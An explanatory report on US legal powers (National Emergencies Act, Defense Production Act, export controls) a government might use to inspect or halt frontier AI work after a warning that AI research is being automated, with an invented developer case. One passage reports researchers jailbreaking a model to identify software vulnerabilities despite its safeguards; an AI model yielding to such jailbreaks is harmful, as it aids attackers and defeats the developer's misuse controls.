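# Emergency legal powers governments could use after a warning that AI research is being automated

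## What a government would need to do after a warning, and where its legal power comes from

Emergency legal powers let a government act faster than its ordinary procedures allow, or do things it is normally forbidden to do. Governments have used them in wars, epidemics and natural disasters, and to freeze the assets of foreign states. They have become relevant to artificial intelligence because frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have begun to use their models for a growing share of the work of building the next ones. If a government learned that this share had passed a level it considered dangerous, it might want to inspect the work, slow it, stop it or take it over within days. Legislatures seldom pass laws that quickly, so the government would have to rely on existing ones. In the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, most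 of the laws that might apply deal with other subjects: military supply, exports, sanctions, public order and product safety.

### Research on private machines

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work themselves, such as writing training code and running experiments. The fullest public account from inside a company is *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Claude remained much weaker at choosing which problems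 to work on.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a second measure, an index that grades research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a short instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out long chains of actions on their own, were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform.

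Both measurements are self-reported. Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may end up grading the work of AI systems. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed earlier evidence of this kind in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion on automated research. METR considered the sample in the report's staff survey too small and the questions too coarse. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a substantial speed-up of research before automation was complete. This matters for the law because a power that applied only after full automation might become available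 after much of the acceleration had already happened.

In this section, a warning is an official finding or a credible report that AI research automation has passed a level the government cares about. When a warning concerns a released product, inspectors can buy the product, test it and order sellers to withdraw it, and customs officers may see it cross a border. Internal use, in which a developer runs a model for its own research without offering it to customers, gives officials no released product to inspect or track. It takes place on private machines, and the company may be selling and exporting nothing. It depends on compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, and on model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, which allow anyone with a copy to run the model.

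Anthropic describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and their inputs are general-purpose. If a law applies only when a model is sold or published, the model could spend months helping to build the next one before the law covers it. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues for this reason that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to an Axios investigation summarised in November 2026 by Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

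### Five things a government might want

After a warning, a government might pursue any of five aims, and a law that serves one may be useless for another.

1. Find out what is happening. Officials would need to know how much of the research the agents do, on which machines, and who holds copies of the weights. Useful records may exist: Mint reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every agent action before it takes effect, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Getting hold of such records is a separate matter. A top official of the National Security Agency said that month that it wanted access to all AI models, but the government testing programme in which the agency plays a key role is voluntary, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported.

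2. Halt or cap the work. A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop or limit specified training or research. Drafting one is harder than it sounds, because the same chips can serve customers one day and research the next, and some automated research is research into safety. In one week of July 2026 about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work; for the part that AI systems themselves drove, the share was about 12 percent. An order to switch everything off would end that work too. A cap would be narrower. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes one version: the Anthropic chief executive wants legal "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole job of improving themselves.

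3. Restrict who has access. This could mean barring particular employees, contractors or foreign partners from the model, or cutting the research agents off from the systems they use.

4. Secure or take possession of compute and model weights. Guarding a data centre against theft or sabotage is a smaller step than seizing it. Weights raise a difficulty that buildings and chips do not, since taking one copy leaves every other copy where it was.

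5. Reach copies and machines abroad. A developer may rent or own data centres in several countries, and an order that stops work in one of them may only move the work to another.

In practice, the first aim comes before the others, because a government that does not know where the copies are cannot tell whether its halt order has worked. Even a completely successful halt at one company would not be enough. Anthropic observes that a voluntary pause by a single laboratory changes which laboratory is ahead and achieves much less than a pause by all of them, and a compulsory halt of one laboratory would have the same limit.

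### An invented case

The following invented case provides one set of facts for testing each law. A US developer owns 200,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that make up most of its compute) in US data centres and another 50,000 in a Gulf state. It employs 2,000 research staff, 600 of whom are foreign nationals. Research agents run most of its experiments on a model the company has never released. The US government then receives a warning and believes it.

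Each of these facts creates a legal problem. A fifth of the chips are abroad, where American officials can't enter a site on US authority alone. The 600 foreign researchers raise export-control issues, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Consumer product laws largely don't apply because the model is unreleased. It is also unclear at the outset whether a copy of the weights is stored in the Gulf, so the government would have to find out in its first days.

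### Where the power comes from

The US government has three possible sources of authority to act against this developer, and other governments' powers fall into roughly the same three groups.

Governments can use the urgent procedures in some ordinary statutes without declaring an emergency. For example, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the US president demand information from companies and put government orders ahead of private ones, among other things. The US government also used export control law in June 2026 for an order against Anthropic's models. Such statutes are quick to use because the procedures already exist. But each statute has its own purpose, and a court may ask whether stopping research inside a private company falls within it.

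Other statutes grant powers only after someone declares an emergency. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, the president must declare a national emergency before using powers that Congress defined in advance. American states have similar laws, which often define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October 2026 commentary, points out that many of these state laws let a governor suspend regulatory statutes and commandeer private property, and that a governor could use those powers on AI.

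The remaining source is inherent executive power, which a president claims directly from the Constitution when no statute applies. President Truman claimed this power in 1952 when he seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court rejected his claim. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* states that the Constitution makes no allowance for suspending any of its provisions in an emergency, apart from habeas corpus (the right to have a court examine one's detention), and that courts can review disputes over how a president uses emergency powers.

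Voluntary arrangements belong to none of the three. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for safeguards from companies but does not bind them. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the president's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do.

The memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* covers eleven groups of existing American powers and considers whether together they could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. Its short answer is "no". But stopping one company for a few weeks is a smaller undertaking than running a permanent licensing system, and a power too narrow to support licensing might be enough for a temporary stop.

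Much therefore depends on the answers to five questions about each instrument. Does triggering it require a finding, a declaration, or only an official's judgment? What can it order, and in particular can it order a company to stop, or only to report or to supply? Does it reach only the developer, or also its cloud provider, its foreign staff and its subsidiary in the Gulf? How long does it last without renewal? Who can review it, before or after it takes effect? People who disagree about AI policy ask similar questions. Anthropic, which favours having the option of a pause, writes that a credible one must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The Cato Institute, whose commentary warns against normalising emergency rule, asks for limits on the threshold, scope and duration of emergency powers. It adds that a laboratory's internal warning should not be enough without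 independent scrutiny. In the invented case, that condition could delay the government by days, since the developer would hold the evidence.

### The National Emergencies Act

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for every American statute that requires a declared national emergency (reprinted in U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*). The president declares the emergency in a proclamation, sends the proclamation immediately to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define an emergency or list facts that the president must find before declaring one. Only the president can make the declaration. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, but his speech changed no law (Gioino, 2026,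 *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

Declaring an emergency lets the president use powers granted by other statutes, and the president must specify which of those statutes the government will use. The declaration by itself gives the president no power over the hypothetical developer, so if none of those statutes allows an order to stop training a model, the president cannot issue one by declaring an emergency.

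A national emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before that date, the president publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress. Presidents can renew an emergency without anyone's consent, and they do so freely. PolicyRisk, an online reference site, counts about 43 national emergencies in force in early 2026. The *Article One Act* (Office of Rep. Roy, 2026), a bill from June 2026, would let an emergency continue only if Congress enacted a resolution approving the renewal.

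Congress can end an emergency earlier by joint resolution. Under the Act's timetable, a committee has fifteen calendar days to report the resolution, the full house votes within three more, and the other house then has the same periods. If both houses used all the time allowed, the resolution would reach the president after 36 days, not counting any negotiation over differences between two versions. Either house can also vote to depart from the timetable. The Act also provides that each house shall meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both houses appear to read this as allowing a vote if a member introduces a resolution, not as requiring one.

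The president who declared an emergency can veto a joint resolution to end it, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, the House fell short of two-thirds, and the emergency continued.

A successful resolution ends the use of the emergency powers from a set date, but under the Act it does not affect action the government has already taken or penalties people have already incurred. If the government had lawfully used an emergency power in the first week to copy the invented developer's weights, nothing in the Act would oblige it to delete the copy when the emergency ended.

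## The Defense Production Act: information, priority orders, allocation of compute and agreed pauses

The Defense Production Act lets the US president direct private industry in the interest of national defense. Since Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, administrations have used it to expand missile production and to speed up deliveries of baby formula, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress has let four of the Act's seven original titles expire, including the one that allowed the president to requisition property. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and control how companies allocate scarce resources. Title III provides loans, subsidies and purchase commitments for expanding production. Title VII contains the Act's definitions, a power to demand information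 and a procedure that lets competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law.

The president can use Title I and the information power without declaring a national emergency, but the Act requires a connection to "national defense". It defines the term as programmes for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity. The definition also covers emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster-relief statute, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

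A report that AI agents now run most of a company's experiments does not obviously fit the Act's definition of national defense. Officials would have to connect it to a danger that does, for instance by arguing that the next model could attack power grids or help terrorists make a pathogen. Earlier government guidance would help them. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the interagency Defense Production Act Committee accepts that agencies may use Title I against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. Some writers on AI risk expect frontier models to contribute to all four. Critics think presidents have already stretched the definition too far. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations of both parties have kept widening it to subsidise industries they favour.

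### Compelling information under section 705

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It covers reports, business records and sworn testimony, and allows officials to inspect a company's premises and property. This is probably the most useful part of the Act for a government that wants to know what 200,000 accelerators are being used for. The president has delegated the power to the Commerce Department.

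Officials can demand only information that is necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act, though this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Before starting an inquiry, they must define its scope and purpose and check that no government agency already holds adequate data.

President Biden used section 705 for AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (roughly, powerful general-purpose models that could threaten national security). The reports had to cover training activities and their security, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which people test whether they can make a model do something harmful. The order did not name section 705, but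 *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies it as the main basis, citing the order's wording and Commerce's later statements. Commerce had begun to require reports by 29 January 2024, when *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the new requirement.

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It would have applied to companies that were conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would also have applied to companies acquiring a computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A leading accelerator at the time performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so roughly 100,000 of them on one fast network would have reached the second threshold.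 The developer in the invented case, with 200,000 accelerators in the United States, would probably have had to report even though it never released its model.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. This ended Biden's instruction to Commerce but left section 705 unchanged, so a president could give a similar instruction again. The new instruction would need different questions, because the thresholds in the proposed rule measured hardware and the size of training runs, and a company could stay below both while its agents took over most of its experiments. After a warning, officials would want to ask what share of research tasks the agents lead, which machines they use, and whether the Gulf data centre holds a copy of the weights.

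Lawyers and politicians disagreed about whether Biden's order was lawful. The better objection was that it required reports on an "ongoing basis", with no end date. Commerce had mostly used section 705 to survey an industry at a single point in time, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls this open-ended reporting unusual, and cites President George H. W. Bush's complaint in 1992 that even collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on the owners and employees of American businesses. Critics also argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The memorandum treats both arguments as legally dubious. No company had sued when the memorandum was published, and the order's revocation left the question of its lawfulness undecided.

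This dispute would matter little in the first days after a warning. A single demand for records, with an inspection to check the answers, is close enough to the traditional use of section 705 that the duration objection hardly applies. The objection would be stronger if the government capped the research and wanted weekly figures for a year to check compliance. If a developer refused to answer, officials would have to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

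### Priority orders

Title I's main powers are in section 101(a). The president can require companies to perform contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others, and can require companies capable of performing such contracts to accept them. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities.

Six federal agencies use these powers on the president's behalf. The Commerce Department administers the main set of regulations, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Each priority order carries a DO or DX rating. A company must fill DO orders before unrated orders, and DX orders before both. The Defense Department reserves DX for its most urgent programmes. A company that receives a rated order passes the rating on to its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order, so an order placed with an AI developer can also bind its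 cloud provider.

A supplier normally has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. The regulations allow deadlines of hours for emergency preparedness orders. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier can reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, or an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale.

Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to deter a company that owns 200,000 accelerators, so any deterrent lies in the possible prison sentence. Section 707 also encourages companies to comply by protecting them from liability if obeying an order makes them break other contracts.

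### The February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that barred it from using Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had directed that all Defense Department AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, judged from the reporting at the time that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which would have gone much further than Biden's reporting duty.

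Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes two demands the government might have been making. It might have wanted Anthropic to provide the existing model without the contractual restrictions, or to retrain Claude so that it no longer resisted the restricted uses.

The first demand has a fair but contested legal basis. The government could argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product, with the same weights, on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, that it offers nobody an unrestricted version, and that the government was therefore ordering a new product. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side was certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language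 arguably favours the government.

Forced retraining is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue from the Act's text, which defines services to include the development of critical technology items. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has argued that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply. Agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) read the Act more broadly. Rozenshtein expects courts to be sceptical, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read vast powers into ambiguous statutes. He compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on a much weaker statute,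 but Rozenshtein thinks courts might still resist forcing a company to build something at odds with its own product.

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply more, whereas after a warning the government would want a developer to do less. Rozenshtein's distinction still matters in the invented case. If officials placed a priority order for access to the developer's unreleased model so their experts could test it, the developer could answer that it does not supply the model to anyone. An unreleased model would therefore be harder to obtain under Title I than a commercial one, although the government would most want to examine the unreleased one.

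The episode also shows how the Act can work without a formal order. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, and that other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. He also thought the threat was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label that led to separate litigation. He and Bullock expected a company that received a formal order to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

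### Two routes to a halt

Title I does not expressly authorize the government to stop research. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* outlines two ways the government might try to do so indirectly. The government could order companies to prioritize work other than developing dangerous models, or allocate chips only to companies that meet its conditions.

The first route would crowd out the research. In the invented case the government would place DX orders for enough computing time to fill all 200,000 US accelerators, and it would have to pay for them. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour, the bill would come to $9.6 million a day, or $288 million for thirty days. The federal government could afford that, but the regulations create other problems:

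- A priority rating puts the government's order first, but the company decides what to postpone. Unless the orders filled every machine, the developer could turn away paying customers and keep its research agents running.

- Nobody may use a rated order to obtain more than they need. Officials would require a real use for the computing time, such as searching government software for weaknesses. An order meant only to keep the chips busy would break the rules of the priority system.

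- The developer may not rent out computing time at all, in which case it could reject the order as one for a service it does not perform. Commerce could overrule the rejection, but the developer could then raise Baker's argument in court.

Allocation comes closer to what the government would want. Commerce could reserve advanced chips for companies that admit inspectors or keep the agents' share of research below a cap. Its regulations also allow a type of allocation order called a directive, which can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, stop using particular materials, services or facilities, or divert them to another purpose. Read literally, this would let Commerce bar the developer from using its data centres for experiments run by agents.

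Under the same regulations, allocation orders are meant for shortages that priority orders cannot solve, or for cases in which priority orders would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. Commerce is also supposed to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. A directive issued to one developer because its research was dangerous would be hard to justify under either rule.

Commerce could amend its own regulations but not the statute. Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. In *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using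 Title I generally, but the statute ties them to control of the civilian market. A president could plausibly find that advanced chips are scarce. It would be harder to show that halting the developer's experiments was necessary to meet a defence need for chips, because the government objects to how the developer uses them.

In the cases below, officials used the Act to send scarce goods to the users they thought needed them most, so none is a precedent for ordering a company to leave its own machines idle because its work is dangerous. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* says that no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The clearest exception is a FEMA rule of April 2020, which barred exports of certain masks and gloves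 without the agency's approval and which FEMA itself described as an allocation. Rozenshtein also gives a different account, in which both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic use.

A directive would therefore match the government's aim better than a priority order, but it would be easier to challenge in court. It might hold for the few days before a judge ruled on a restraining order. It would have little effect abroad, because American officials could not enforce it inside the Gulf data centre, even if the US company told its staff there to obey.

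Title III could help with a different aim, securing the weights. The government can't use it to compel anyone, but could use it to pay for better protection of a data centre and attach conditions to the money. For most Title III purchases and subsidies, the president must personally determine that the technology is essential to national defense and that this kind of support is the most cost-effective and expedient remedy for a shortfall. The Act's fund can carry over at most $750 million in unspent money from one year to the next.

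### An agreed pause under section 708

If several frontier developers agreed to stop training larger models, they would risk prosecution and private lawsuits, because antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to limit output with great suspicion, whatever their motive. Section 708 lets the president sponsor a "voluntary agreement" between companies to help provide for the national defense, and gives participants a defense against civil and criminal antitrust claims over what they do under it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists a pause, or an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs, as possible terms of such an agreement.

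After the president authorises the use of section 708, the sponsoring agency announces meetings with the companies. These meetings are open to the public unless defence or confidentiality concerns require otherwise. The agency then drafts an agreement with the companies and the antitrust authorities. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the agreement takes effect only if the attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, finds it necessary for a national-defence objective and finds that no less restrictive alternative could reasonably achieve that objective. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement, and the attorney general reports on it every year to Congress and the president.

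The Trump administration has recently used section 708 for two purposes, expanding munitions production and increasing the supply of nuclear energy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 authorised the munitions agreement. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for it, said it would let companies "essentially collude" on supply-chain problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that he had been working on the idea since about September 2025. That suggests about nine months of preparation before the authorisation, and the agreement itself still had to be written. To use section 708 within days of a warning, a government would need to have settled most of the text with the developers beforehand.

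An agreed pause could bind a company and its American rivals at the same time, which a halt order against one company cannot do. The agreement could also cover matters that Title I handles badly, such as which safety experiments may continue, how inspectors verify the pause and what ends it. But a developer that thought it was ahead could decline to sign, and section 708 would not compel it to join. Foreign competitors could also continue unless they joined.

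The scope of the legal protection is also uncertain. It covers only actions within the terms of the agreement and excludes anyone who acts for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. Mondaq notes that no court has published a decision on how far the protection extends. Both recent agreements are meant to increase production, and a rival or customer harmed by a pause could argue that an agreement to reduce production falls outside the section's purpose. The attorney general's finding would make that argument harder to win, especially if the pause covered a narrow class of experiments for a fixed period.

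### Expiry and reform

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. The 2014 renewal lasted five years and the 2019 renewal lasted six, though some earlier ones were shorter. Congress missed the 2025 deadline, and the expiring powers lapsed from October until November, when a new law revived them until 30 January 2026. Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026.

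Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, a stopgap funding law, sets the Defense Production Act's current expiry date of 11 December 2026. The law's text appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed this text by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House cleared it by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September. The House accepted the Senate's wording, so the bill could go to the president, who signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

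Congress could extend the Act again in another stopgap law or attach a longer renewal to a larger bill, such as the annual defence policy bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), published in late October, described a short extension into January or March 2027 as one likely outcome for government funding and other expiring programmes. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

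If the deadline passed without an extension, only four sections would stay in force:

| Section | What it does |
|---|---|
| 104 | Limits use of the Act for wage and price controls without Congress's approval |
| 707 | Protects companies that comply with orders under the Act |
| 708 | Allows voluntary agreements with antitrust protection |
| 721 | Provides for national security review of foreign investments |

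If the Act lapsed, the government could still sponsor an agreed pause, but it could not issue new priority or allocation orders. Contracts already made under the Act would continue. An existing allocation order might not, since it is not a contract. It is also unclear whether the president could still demand information under section 705. The section allows such demands for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but the sunset clause does not list it among the surviving sections. If the warning in the invented case arrived during a lapse, officials could cite the two-year wording for their first demand for records, but the developer would have a serious argument for refusing.

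A bill before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill, the Congressional Research Service reports. In June, Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding a version of the House bill to the annual defence bill (Davidson, 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

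The most important change for an AI warning would limit the president's use of Title I powers to national emergencies he had declared, natural disasters declared under the disaster-relief statute, and public health emergencies determined by the health secretary. The president currently needs no such declaration. Davidson's version would also delete "or appropriate" from the phrase "necessary or appropriate", which would give a company a stronger argument that an order went further than national defense required. It would limit control over the general civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible 180-day extension, and raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000.

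The bill would also expand the Act's definition of national defense to emphasise public health events, without settling whether the term covers AI research. It would raise the cap on the Title III fund's unspent balance to $2 billion and move many Title III decisions from the president to agency officials. Davidson's version would bar the government from using Title III to acquire shares in a company if the government's total holding would reach 15 percent or more, so it could not use Title III to buy a frontier developer.

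In the hypothetical case, the new condition on Title I would probably delay the government only briefly, since the president can declare a national emergency alone and immediately. The developer could still argue that automated research was not an emergency, or that the order did not address the emergency. The larger obstacle would still be that the existing text gives the president powers to obtain and distribute supplies but does not mention stopping dangerous research.

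## Export controls used as a stop order

Export controls require companies to get the government's permission before they send certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. They are meant to prevent transfers, whereas the main powers in the Defense Production Act are meant for obtaining supplies. The Commerce Department can impose export controls on a single company overnight. It did so in June 2026, when an order about foreigners' access to two Anthropic models led the company to switch both off for all customers worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

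### What the regulations cover

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. An item can be a physical product, software or technology, which includes information needed to develop, produce or use another item. BIS keeps a control list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for export to some or all countries. Licence requirements can also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.

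Some rules depend on what the recipient will do with an item, so they can apply even if the item isn't on the list. For example, an exporter needs a licence if it knows or has reason to suspect that an item will help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar rule covers military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

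If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Green card holders don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose, so under a control that applies to every country, a Chinese citizen with a green card could see material that a British colleague on a work visa could not.

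The regulations generally exempt published software and information, meaning material that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption because its software was widely available. The argument seems weak for the model itself, since customers could use it but not copy it or pass it on. The developer in the invented case could not make the argument, because it has released nothing.

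### How a letter binds one company

BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that specified exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts that in August 2022 BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences to export certain chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. A broader public rule has often followed.

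To use the military-intelligence rule, BIS must judge that there is an "unacceptable risk" of an item being used by, or diverted to, a foreign military-intelligence service. No one has to declare an emergency first, so the letter is one of the fastest instruments available after a warning. However, it can only require a licence for the kinds of transfer the regulations cover.

### Eighteen days in June

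Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said the White House then asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei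 declined.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including those among its own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

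Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows "is-informed" letters about military-intelligence risks. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it, and that Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's ordinary online system.

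According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American citizens. Checking account holders' nationality would not have been enough, because many companies connect their own software to Anthropic's models, and a foreign employee of an American customer could send prompts through that software without Anthropic knowing who wrote them. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

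Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick for an explanation of its legal and factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which technical tests supported it, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. On 23 June, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

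On Friday 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the control. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5, although it was the version with stronger safeguards.

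Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. His letter cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion and Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it released current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce could reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

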